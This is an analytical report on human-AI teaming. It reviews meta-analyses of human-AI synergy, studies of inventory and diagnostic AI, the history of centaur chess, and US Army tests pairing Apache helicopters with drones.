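In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the machine gave its input and a person made the final decision. This arrangement is much closer to an officer consulting planning software than to a pilot assigning tasks to uncrewed aircraft or a crew supervising a gun that can fire by itself.

Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and machines in advance. Their average effect was positive, but the confidence interval runs from a substantial loss to a large gain, so the review provides almost no evidence about teams in which each member does a different job. It does provide strong evidence against assuming that a person with a veto improves a good machine.

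Some participants were doctors, but others were students or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The students and crowdworkers may have had less skill and less reason to try hard than a trained crew.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which human-machine teams did not beat the machine alone on three difficult tasks, even though the examples differed from the data on which the machine had learned. The experiment partly addresses an objection that supporters of military teams could raise, that laboratory tasks are too predictable to show the value of people, who are supposed to help when something unfamiliar happens. Three tasks can't settle the matter, but the result shows that unfamiliar cases do not automatically give people the advantage.

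Another limitation, noted in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that the experiments predate the current leading language models and mostly involved systems that sort cases into categories. The losses may also have been fading, since *Confirmation bias* reports that the review found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023.

### Results with generative AI

Newer studies do not suggest that the losses were fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, repeating the process as new studies appear. By 26 October 2026 the review covered 1,955 results from 420 papers and had almost no overlap with the earlier set.

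As before, teams did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.53) but worse than their better member working alone (*g* = −0.35). The confidence interval for the second figure, −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so the difference does not show that teams are getting worse. When eight unusual experiments were removed, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

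There is much less evidence on synergy than the total suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. Most researchers still ask only whether AI helps people, even though AI can now often do the whole task.

Three of the review's other findings bear on how to build a team:

- Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task did better, both against people alone and against the better member.
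- Explanations from the AI went with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a matching benefit for synergy.
- Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

Explanations can raise people's scores without making them better at judging when the AI is right, which may explain why the finding on explanations seems to conflict with the earlier review. If the AI is usually right, anything that persuades people to accept its answers will bring their scores closer to the AI's. To outscore the AI, people also have to recognise its mistakes, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could make that harder.

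These comparisons are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The features also overlap. AI was well ahead of people on decision tasks but close to them on creation tasks, so the apparent advantage of creative work in 2024 might partly reflect a more even match between the person and the AI.

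The AI agents that read the papers may also have introduced errors. An auditing agent built on a different company's model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but that is a small sample. The review also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the systems it covers are already out of date. Even so, two nearly separate sets of studies gave the same result, so the lack of synergy is unlikely to have been peculiar to older technology.

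### Recent tests with all three measurements

Individual experiments from 2026 show where people can still contribute. *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, introduced in the previous section, gives the clearest evidence of synergy. In a classroom game, 69 participants ordered stock for three products, using a different decision-making arrangement for each. When a language model recommended each order and the participant made the final decision, the team outperformed its better member by 10%.

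The participants helped most when the model misread the situation. For example, when an order never arrived and the model missed it, people could notice and reorder. The researchers also estimated that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. They could not observe the same person with and without the model on the same product, so they calculated this minimum by comparing the spread of scores in the two conditions.

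How the work was divided also mattered. In another version of the game, the model placed the orders and participants could give it general guidance every four rounds. This team scored 0.464, against 0.534 when people made the final decision, and did no better than the model without guidance. This version is the closest of these experiments to Kaminski's six knobs, where a pilot gives broad instructions and the aircraft do the rest. Ordering stock is very different from air combat, but the result suggests that moving a person from individual decisions to general direction can remove the benefit of having them.

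A second machine can also provide some of the benefit of a partner. On 1,320 ordering problems with no people involved, a conventional algorithm scored 0.445 and the language model Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494. When the model received the algorithm's recommendation and could change it, the score rose to 0.538. The algorithm was better at precise calculation and the model at spotting shifts in demand. Combining these different strengths was useful, as the argument for teaming predicts.

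Tests on a wider range of questions have found much smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI was 19 percentage points more accurate than people on average. The researchers looked closely at questions where the AI had low confidence, because people should have the best chance of helping there. On those questions, the AI alone got 37.7% right, and people given help based on its top two answers got 38.3%. All three ways of combining people and AI beat both the people alone and the AI alone on this subset. But in a comparison where people trailed the AI by 25.4 points, the best combinations beat it by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

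*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested rules that decide, question by question, whether to use a person's answer or the AI's. On one set of 717 questions, unaided people got 46.1% right and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 53.4%. The best rule only matched Sonnet alone. Always picking the right answer when either the person or Sonnet had it would have scored 70.4%, 17 points more than Sonnet. People were therefore right on many questions that Sonnet got wrong, but the rules did not reliably identify those questions. This gap is the best argument for more research on teams, but it is also a reason not to assume that they will succeed.

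### Doctors and diagnostic AI

Medicine is a useful comparison for military work because professionals in both fields make serious decisions with incomplete information. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

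The system's elaborate design explains little of its lead. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with only a short prompt. The debating agents added about four points and cut estimated costs by roughly $3,000 per case. Weaker models gained much more from the agents.

The comparison was unfavorable to the doctors in some respects, because each worked alone and the study did not include the specialists or medical teams who would normally handle such difficult cases. The patients were also simulated. These limitations weaken any claim that the system could replace a hospital, but they do not remove the gap of 47 points, or the gap of more than 33 points on ordinary emergencies.

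The reported results compare physicians with the AI but include no physicians who used the AI. The study therefore shows how well the AI performs, but not whether a doctor would improve or worsen its results. The same is true of the main finding in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), an account of a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed six clinical settings in which researchers had measured clinicians alone, AI alone and clinicians with AI help. In all six, clinicians with AI help did worse than the AI alone.

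The correction identity gives a rough estimate of how often physicians would have to accept MAI-DxO's correct answers for a team to beat the system alone. If their errors are unrelated to the system's, then on the difficult cases only the physician would be right about 6% of the time, and only the system about 53% of the time. A physician who never gave up a right answer could correct the system only in that 6% of cases. To beat the system, that physician would also have to accept its answer in about 89% of the cases where only the system was right.

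On the emergency cases, where the gap is smaller, the required rate is about 78%. The endoscopists in the colorectal study reached 77%, and the radiologists in the knee study reached 16%. The required rate is probably higher than estimated here, because people and machines tend to fail on the same hard cases, which leaves fewer errors for a physician to correct. But discussing a case with the system could lead to a right answer that neither would have found alone, which would make synergy easier.

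Finding out whether doctors working with the system outperform either alone would require testing them as a team, and Microsoft's next study may not include such a test. UA.News reports that consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess will use the system alongside their usual treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The study would use real patients instead of simulated ones, but it would still compare the doctor with the machine.

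## What chess showed, and when the human contribution faded

Most laboratory experiments measure a team once, with one machine. In competitive chess, people have teamed up with engines (programs that evaluate positions and choose moves) from 1998 onwards, while the engines went from roughly the world champion's level to far beyond it. Tournaments are less controlled than experiments, but they give some idea of how the human contribution changed as the machines improved.

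### From Deep Blue to León

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov lost a six-game match in New York to IBM's Deep Blue, 3½–2½. No computer had previously beaten a reigning world champion in a match, and Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 the year before. The 1997 machine could analyse more than 200 million positions per second, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). Kasparov accused IBM of cheating but later became an advocate of working with AI, according to Axios' *Lessons from 20th anniversary of AI's most stunning victory* (2017).

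A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates the crossover to 2006, when the best machine's rating first exceeded the best human's in the records of the Swedish Chess Computer Association. (A chess rating is calculated from a player's results against other rated players.) In 2003 Kasparov still tied matches with two commercial programs, as he recalled in the *New York Review of Books* (Kasparov 2010).

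In the same essay he wrote that the defeat had left him wondering what would happen if a person and a machine played as partners. He tried it in June 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and the help of the chess engine Fritz 5. In two of the six games they could also consult a database of past games. The match ended 3–3.

The León match showed that the format worked. It could not show whether a human-machine team outperforms a person or machine alone, because both players had the same kind of help and neither team played against Fritz alone.

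### The first freestyle tournament

Freestyle chess made that comparison possible, at least in principle. Players may use any engines, databases and human helpers during the game, or let an engine play alone. The best-known series was the eight PAL/CSS tournaments, played online between 2005 and 2008. Their sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, was also developing Hydra, a chess computer with many processors and specialised hardware.

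ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that a 16-processor version of Hydra, playing without human involvement, scored 3½ points from 8 games in the main event of the first Freestyle tournament. A 32-processor version with some human intervention scored 4, although its operators had installed it only two days earlier and had not fully tested it. An entry called ZackS came first with 6½, although most people had expected Hydra to win easily.

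Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). Only one, Dieb Fritz, was a machine running without human intervention, and it lost to the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a less powerful computer. ChessBase concluded at that stage that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

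A week later ZackS won the tournament, and its members turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they used three ordinary computers and four engines to beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a strong colleague 2½ to 1½ in the final. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen just under 1400. These are ordinary ratings for club players, about 1,000 points below a grandmaster's.

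### What a centaur did during a game

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They did much of the work before the game. For the decisive game against Dobrov, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on the server and that they thought Dobrov would not expect. After 16 moves they were still playing from preparation and had gained two minutes on the clock, while Dobrov was using up his time.

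After the opening, they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or on what the engines agreed on. Each of them explored different lines, and when either found something promising, they compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. Occasionally they went against both. On move 23 against Dobrov, almost every engine recommended a pawn move, but they moved their queen because they thought it would force Dobrov's queen to a worse square. They won, though the engines' move might have won too.

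People could also direct the search. An engine looks only a limited number of moves ahead, so it can misjudge a position whose consequences lie just beyond that limit, a weakness known as the horizon effect. A person who suspects this can play a few moves forward on the screen and have the engine search again from there.

Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gives an example from a later tournament, which he directed. Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check that depended on sacrificing a rook for a benefit about ten moves later. In tests after the game, the engine Houdini 4 took 80 minutes to rank the check as the best move, and another engine, Stockfish, took three minutes to find it. But once someone entered the check and the obvious moves that followed, Stockfish found the key sacrifice in about half a minute.

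Günes did not do this. He spent three and a half minutes on the move, trusted engines that evaluated the position as a draw, and drew. Meanwhile, his opponent had noticed the winning check because the opponent's engine, Komodo, was analysing it. The game shows what a person could add and how over-reliance on engines could waste that contribution.

The third job was to decide between engines when they disagreed. Players in 2014 told Nickel that they used Stockfish for its depth of calculation, Houdini for its balanced judgement and Komodo for endgames. Knowing which to trust in a given position took skill. Engines also often rate several moves as equal, and choosing between those moves was another skill.

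All of this took time. An engine playing alone had more time to calculate, because it could reply instantly from its opening book (a stored list of prepared moves) and keep calculating while its opponent thought. People also made clerical mistakes. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists seven games from the same 2014 event in which somebody clicked on the wrong square or entered the wrong move. One of these mistakes allowed checkmate in a game that should have been a draw. In the terms used earlier, these are wrong overrides, and a better engine would not prevent them.

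### Kasparov's formula

Kasparov drew a general lesson from the 2005 result. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity (Ep. 22)* (2017), he said that a "weak human player plus machine plus a better process" beats a very powerful machine and, more remarkably, also beats a strong human player with a machine and a worse process.

The evidence for the two claims differs. The second, that a good process can make up for weak chess, has some support from the final, where the amateurs beat a grandmaster's team. But three of the four games were draws, so one game decided the match, and two equally strong teams would produce such a result quite often. ZackS's earlier wins in the qualifier and the main event, each by a full point, are better evidence. Even so, Stephen called the first two rounds of the main event very lucky, and the pair thought they probably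 had a lost position at one point in their quarter-final.

"Weak" is also a misleading word for Cramton and Stephen. Stephen was a statistician and database administrator who had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server. Both men were weak at chess without a computer but very experienced at playing with one, which was the skill the tournament tested. Kasparov seems to have accepted this distinction, since he left himself off the list of good operators despite being, as he put it, a very good chess player.

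Nobody measured "process" separately from results. If winning is the only evidence that a team had the better process, no result could disprove the formula.

The claim about powerful machines has a more basic problem, which is that ZackS finished well ahead of the unaided Hydra and Dieb Fritz but used different hardware, engines and openings. Measuring what Cramton and Stephen added would have required a separate entry with their three computers and four engines but without them, perhaps using a simple rule to choose among the engines' moves, and there was no such entry. The 2005 tournament shows that well-organised amateurs with engines could beat grandmasters with engines, but it gives only weak evidence that people improved on the best machine, because very few machines entered alone.

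### Machines alone in the later tournaments

Machines did much better the following year. Vigi Varkey won the second tournament's main event in March 2006, scoring 7½ out of 8. Nickel's *Freestyle tournament* reports that Varkey let an engine called Rybka play on a single ordinary computer "without human intervention". Most of the 30 or so titled players failed to reach the final.

Zor_champ won the final using Hydra, which by then had 64 processors. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster whose own team had faced Zor_champ in the last round, believed that the human operator contributed to the win, although an unaided Hydra had played under the same name in 2005. In ChessBase's *Before the 3rd PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament on June 16-18*, he wrote that the operator did not rely completely on Hydra and "played as a centaur", coordinating several engines and using them critically. He presented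 this as something one "must assume", so it is a well-informed rival's judgement, and he gave no count of the moves on which the operator overruled the machine.

The second champion was probably a human-machine team whose operator intervened little and whose computer was by far the biggest in the field. We therefore cannot tell from its win how much the operator contributed and how much the hardware did.

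Nickel reports in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that a team led by Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, came second and a Rybka playing unassisted came third. Rajlich's team, which included two international masters and a grandmaster, was the only entry to go undefeated. In the sixth tournament, in 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control played alone and came first of 112 entries in the main event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). But it came sixth in the final, which Rajlich's team won (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

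| Tournament | Stage | Best machine playing alone | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2005 | Main event | 6th | ZackS, a team |
| First, 2005 | Knock-out | Lost in quarter-final | ZackS, a team |
| Second, 2006 | Main event | 1st | Rybka, alone |
| Second, 2006 | Final | 3rd | Hydra with an operator |
| Sixth, 2007 | Main event | 1st | Mission Control, alone |
| Sixth, 2007 | Final | 6th | Rajlich, a team |

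In both later tournaments, a machine won the open stage and a team won the final. Two tournaments could produce this pattern by chance, but Nickel offers a plausible explanation. In the open stage, players learned their next opponent's name at short notice. In the final, they knew all their opponents beforehand and could prepare openings against each one, as Varkey's opponents did in 2006. If Nickel is right, much of what people contributed was preparation for known opponents.

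The size of the human advantage also depended partly on the time control, which the organisers chose. After the second tournament, they lengthened the games from 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, saying openly that they wanted to relieve the time pressure on centaurs playing against engines. The change could reasonably be seen as making the contest fairer or as favouring the centaurs.

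### Regan's analysis of the moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, avoided some of these problems by evaluating the moves instead of the results. His University at Buffalo study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compared 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Each performance consisted of at least 100 moves by one player in one event or part of a match. Regan evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, a 2013 engine stronger than any available to the players. An earlier version of the study had used Rybka 3, which might have favoured the many teams that had played with Rybka.

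Regan first measured how often a player chose the same move as Stockfish. Teams and computers contributed equal numbers of performances, so if they were equally good, each would have taken about half the top places. The teams took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100.

His second measure was average error, or how much worse the chosen moves were than the best available ones by Stockfish's evaluation. The teams did "not quite break even" on this measure. They did no better when he scaled the errors to account for positions where one side was already ahead.

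The two findings are consistent if the teams found the best move more often but made larger errors when they missed it. Players might do this if they usually got good advice from several engines but sometimes misread it or ran short of time. However, Regan traced the second finding to one group of computer performances, from long engine-testing matches played at a slower pace than the freestyle games. Those engines had more time to calculate, so the comparison of average error is somewhat unfair to the teams, although many teams had the advantage of several computers.

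This is the best evidence that centaurs of 2005 to 2008 played differently from the engines of their day, and that their moves more often matched the choices of a later, better engine. The teams still led on matching moves when Regan added performances by engines from the following five years. These results are weaker evidence that the teams played better overall, and even the favourable measure covers only the top-ranked performances.

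### Which human skills mattered

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared how the same people performed in ordinary tournaments and as centaurs, paired with chess engines. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025), they found no correspondence between the two, so strong players were not reliably strong centaurs. Krakowski and colleagues concluded that the machine had replaced traditional chess skill and that success depended on other abilities, possibly data analysis and configuring the engines.

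This supports the part of Kasparov's formula about weak players. Chess knowledge may still be useful to a centaur, though. Weak players who enter a freestyle tournament are probably unusually good with engines, which would hide some of the benefit of playing well. Even Cramton and Stephen knew far more about chess than most people.

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated a centaur using two chess programs. Maia, trained only on human games, stood in for the person and played at about the level of a strong amateur. Leela had learned only by playing against itself. When both recommended the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between them, so the simulation isolated the human job of knowing which program to trust.

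In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish on a weak setting, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| Who played or chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team, strong engine choosing after a shallow search | 0.478 |
| Team, strong engine choosing at its best search depth | 0.501 |
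| Team, manager trained on game results | 0.544 |
| Team, "oracle" that could simulate the opponent | 0.799 |

Every manager in the table produced synergy, but choosing at random did not. A much deeper understanding of chess barely improved the choices, while a manager that had never learned the rules and was not shown the two recommended moves did better. It had learned from results which positions suited which partner. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the strong engine evaluated each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, when its two weaker partners would. A grandmaster running a centaur could make the same mistake.

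The expert manager also shows why synergy between two team members may not matter much if something better is available. At its deepest setting, the engine that helped the team score about 0.5 would have scored 0.942 playing alone.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed and replaced Leela with successively stronger versions, testing each pair against an opponent of about Leela's strength. Both the expert and the trained manager still beat Leela alone when the gap between the partners was moderate, but neither did at the two larger gaps. The oracle continued to find large gains by siding with Maia occasionally, in a small number of important decisions that the realistic managers could not identify.

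Chess is a good model of how a human contribution can fade. The person may still be useful in some positions, but those positions become so rare that nobody can tell them from the many in which the machine is right.

However, part of the oracle's score came from knowing how the opponent would reply, which no player knows. The simulation also paired Maia only with Leela, and a second machine with a different style might have supplied just as many useful moves.

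Players in the 1980s could state a rule of thumb. In a set of test positions from that period, machines were better at tactics and people at long-term questions such as pawn structure. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for a modern equivalent, using features such as the number of pieces, king safety and each side's mobility. No single feature helped much in deciding when to prefer Maia, and a simple weighted sum of them produced no synergy. A complicated combination worked, but a person could hardly apply it at the board.

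Unlike Krakowski and colleagues, they think a centaur operator needs at least some knowledge of chess, because their manager learned some chess during training and paid more attention to pieces under attack.

### 2013 to 2017: the lead disappears

By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about freestyle chess as a model for future work, found it hard to see any major advantage for human-engine teams over engines alone. He did not expect any significant advantage to last much longer.

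The most useful measurement from this period comes from the 2014 Freestyle Battle. Thirty entrants each played all the others, and before every round they could choose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and engines playing alone. The centaurs had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, scoring 55.7%.

That lead is small. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 50% to 62%, so luck could nearly account for it. The centaurs also played White, which has the advantage of moving first, more often than Black. They scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% with an equal share of each colour.

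Differences in hardware also make the results harder to interpret. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine called Cryptic on very powerful machines. The centaurs won 4 games against it, lost 4 and drew 22. All of their lead came from the 66 games against other engines, where they scored 58%. Some of those engines may have been running on slower computers than the centaurs had.

But the engines that played alone used opening books their owners had prepared, and preparation was one of the main things people were good at. The comparison therefore measures only what a person added during the game.

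Centaurs still took the top places. Intagrand finished first with 20½ points from 29 games, and Maximus came second with 19½ (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). According to Ang's *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (2014), Intagrand was a team of four that included a specialist in opening books and databases, while Alvin Alcala played as Maximus by himself. More than half of the entrants always played as centaurs and most of the others usually did, so a centaur would probably have won even if centaurs had no advantage.

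In April 2017 Cowen asked Kasparov whether a person with a set of programs was still better than the strongest program alone. Kasparov replied that there was "no doubt about it", provided the operator was good. In Business Insider's *Artificial intelligence and the interplay between machine learning and humans* (2017), he explained that machines had only narrow weaknesses left, but that human advice could be vital in the special situations where those weaknesses appeared.

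This is the same idea as the rare, important decisions in Shoresh and Loewenstein's model, and it could well be true without producing many wins. The opponent in Cowen's question, a cluster of computers running Rybka, was also a poor test. Kasparov said he would probably bet against it. Rybka had dominated chess from 2007 to 2010, but by 2014 Nickel was already describing it as out of fashion.

That same spring an engine, Zor, won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament run by the website Infinity Chess. The best centaur finished third. A table from late in the event, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* (Ozymandias, 2017), shows Zor with 7½ points from 12 games and two centaurs with 7 each. The centaurs had drawn 83% of their games and Zor 75%. This suggests that adding a person no longer produced a visible gain at this speed of play. However, a half-point lead does not prove that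 the engine was better, and Ozymandias warned that the engine and centaur labels might not show who was really playing.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. A human-engine team that needs time to think should do best under these conditions, so any remaining human contribution to chess should be easiest to find here.

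Correspondence players think they still contribute. In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, says that copying an engine's moves can earn a fairly decent rating but won't take anyone to the top. He was still using a computer from 2008. He made the engine examine ideas that neither he nor the engine had considered, going through the pawn moves, then the knight moves, then the bishop moves, and keeping notes. He also searched his opponents' old games for openings that nobody had properly tested, and prepared traps in them.

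Jon Edwards, who won the world championship that ended in 2022, has said that planning is his main contribution. In one game he spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to push a pawn one square. He believed no computer would consider that sequence, but he then failed to find a win.

That was typical of the whole championship. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that Edwards won two games and drew 14. One win came from an opponent's apparent clerical error, and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding wins from those two sources, 119 of the championship's remaining 120 games were draws. Edwards had spent thousands of hours trying unsuccessfully to win one game by better play.

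As at León, both sides had engines, so the championship compared teams with other teams, and its results do not show that people add nothing. They do show that any human contribution could be worth very little in points. If one group of players had scored every ordinary win in those 120 games, its score would have been 50.4% instead of 50%. If Edwards understood some positions better than his computer did, that made no difference to the score.

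Morrow had expected this. He said that draws were becoming more common as players effectively solved one opening after another, and that a careful player could soon avoid losing altogether. He didn't expect correspondence play by centaurs to last much longer as a real contest, but he was certain that AlphaZero, the self-taught program from Google's DeepMind, would not beat him in such a game. Both views can be right, because a centaur that never loses may only be doing what a good engine would do by itself.

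A better test would give an unaided engine and a centaur the same hardware and start their games from unbalanced positions. Organisers of engine championships already choose risky openings to reduce draws. With more decisive games, a small difference in judgement could show up in the results.

### Why the contribution shrank

Most of this follows from the correction identity, because better engines left people fewer mistakes to correct. In 2005 engines made strategic mistakes that an experienced operator could predict. By 2014, Nickel noted, ordinary four-core computers played without error in many positions that had defeated slower machines, particularly endgames. Faster hardware and human help both added less than before. People could still wrongly override the engine, they were just as likely to slip with the mouse, and their thinking still used up clock time.

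The corrections humans could still make counted for less because most games were drawn, and a slightly better move doesn't change the result when both sides can hold the position. About two-thirds of games in the 2014 Freestyle Battle were draws, as were 72.5% of the games between two centaurs.

Software also took over choosing between engines. Cowen argued in February 2024, in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, that this had been the person's main contribution. Engines then became so strong that pairing a person with them no longer made sense. When engines built on different principles later appeared, the choice mattered again, but by then a program could make it. DeepMind researchers combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained to play differently, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone. It switched to another version when one got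 stuck.

Cowen's description is too narrow for the 2005 winners, who also prepared openings and steered the analysis. The centaur story had tied the benefit of diversity to a human partner, but the DeepMind result showed that diversity could still help a very strong chess player without coming from a person.

### How long the advantage lasted

How long human-machine teams kept their advantage over chess engines alone depends on the start and end dates chosen. The period could start in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, in 2005, when teams and engines alone first met in the PAL/CSS series, or in 2006, when the best machine's rating passed the best human's. It could end in 2013, when informed observers began to doubt the advantage, or in 2017, when an engine won a major freestyle event.

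A reasonable range is 7 years (2006 to 2013) to 12 years (2005 to 2017). The 2014 measurement fits this range well because it shows a small lead that had already disappeared against the best-equipped engine. Starting from Deep Blue would extend the period to as much as 20 years, but that gives too much weight to one close match. Kasparov could still tie good programs six years later, and the León event did not test whether a team could beat a machine alone.

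Even 7 to 12 years may overstate how long the teams had an advantage. That range depends on their having had a real advantage at the start, and the evidence for that is a handful of tournaments and Regan's mixed result.

Other estimates differ widely, partly because they describe different games. In fast games against unfamiliar opponents, an unaided engine was already winning in March 2006, less than a year after ZackS's win. In correspondence chess, nobody can name an end date because draws hide any remaining advantage. People also disagree about what counts as a human contribution. The human contribution lasted longer if it includes the opening book a person prepared the month before, rather than only decisions made during the game.

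When the human contribution faded also depends on the standard of proof. Kasparov asked whether there were still positions where a person could help, and there probably were. Cowen looked for a visible difference in results, and by 2013 he could hardly see one. The essayist Gwern went further in a 2018 comment, relayed in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018). Gwern said any useful combination of person and machine would last no more than ten years before the person became a liability, which is about right for freestyle chess.

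## Crews working with uncrewed aircraft and other vehicles

A helicopter crew and a drone usually do different parts of a longer job from different places, whereas a chess player and an engine work on the same decision. A delay or mistake in one part of the job affects the rest. The laboratory reviews contain almost no evidence on this kind of team, so most of what is known comes from military tests, many of them small.

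### How an Apache and a drone share an attack

The Apache and the Gray Eagle are a well-documented pair. In a typical mission during the US Army's 2012 test of a new Apache model, the work went in this order:

1. **Sensing.** The Gray Eagle arrived over the target area while the helicopters were still on the ground, and its camera searched for enemy vehicles.
2. **Passing data.** The Apache crew connected to the drone from the airfield and watched its video. This is level 2 on the NATO scale described earlier.
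3. **Assigning targets.** If the connection allowed, the crew took control of the camera (level 3), marked the vehicles and stored their positions. The crew then took off and kept watching the video for about half an hour on the way.
4. **Authorising.** The crew decided whether to fire, under the same rules that apply to any other Apache attack.
5. **Striking.** The helicopters moved to a firing position and attacked, still using the drone's video or camera.

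The crew can also use the drone's laser to mark a target for the Apache's Hellfire missile, which can home in on the reflected light. The helicopter can then fire from farther away or from behind a hill. At level 4, the crew can also move the drone to get a better view.

Sometimes the helicopter itself contributes little. *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability* (Van Riper, 2014) describes a 2013 test in which a Gray Eagle drone sent video to an Apache more than 100 km away. The Apache's crew used the video to direct artillery fire and destroyed the target without leaving their assembly area. Their judgement may have been essential, but they could probably have exercised it as well from a truck with the same screen and radio.

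Crews also use the higher levels of control less than the technology allows. In Afghanistan, according to Breaking Defense, one unit's Apache crews watched the Gray Eagle's video more often than they controlled its camera. They had practised controlling its flight path before deploying but did not do so in the war.

### What the Apache tests measured

The most favourable figures come from a study for the Army's 2010 drone plan. *Army Eyes Mixed UAV Pilot Formations* (2010) reports that crewed helicopters found 70% of targets alone and 90% when working with Shadow drones. Colonel Chris Carlile, who led work on the plan, said one reason for the improvement was that a Shadow could fly about 10 km ahead and direct Kiowa scout helicopter crews to the enemy before the enemy spotted them.

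The study compared crews with and without a drone, so it shows augmentation. The report gives no figure for Shadows searching without helicopters, and the drones might have found most of the 90% by themselves. It also doesn't give the number of trials, and it only assumes that the crews destroyed the targets they found.

The 2012 test was more realistic and much less encouraging. Five new Apaches and five older ones flew 28 missions against a live opposing force at the National Training Center in California. The testers varied the helicopter model, the type of mission, the time of day and whether a Gray Eagle took part. A panel scored each mission from 1 (the enemy destroyed the Apaches before they had found anything) to 5 (a complete success).

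Five of the 15 missions with drone support failed completely, compared with none of the 13 without it, and missions with the drone scored lower on average. If the drone made no difference, a gap in average scores at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. That is too often to conclude that the drone did harm, but the test does not show that it helped the average crew.

Missions failed partly because the drone often gave the crews no useful information and at times distracted them. Before one successful mission, the crews spent 45 minutes on the ground identifying targets in the drone's video. The next mission began after a quick reset, without that preparation, and failed.

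DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, summarised the results more positively. It reported that when the new Apaches had live drone video "containing actionable intelligence", they found targets and fired missiles from farther away than the older ones, and succeeded more often. But this compares new helicopters that had useful video with older helicopters, so it cannot separate the drone's effect from the helicopter's. It also leaves out the missions in which the video was no use, and a commander cannot know beforehand which those will be. DOT&E's summary does not include the number of helicopters lost with and without the drone.

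DOT&E's *Lot 4 AH-64E Apache Attack Helicopter Follow-on Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2014) compared crews who received target positions over Link 16, a military network that lets aircraft share what they have found, with crews who relied on their own sensors. This data helped crews find small groups of vehicles faster, but they found groups of five or more just as quickly without it. The data made no difference to whether missions succeeded.

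Even the gain in speed may be overstated, because the testers generated the target positions in a laboratory from the vehicles' true coordinates, which made them much more accurate than those an airborne sensor would normally provide. The crews liked having the data, but their approval is poor evidence of better results, since the missions they flew with the data were no more successful.

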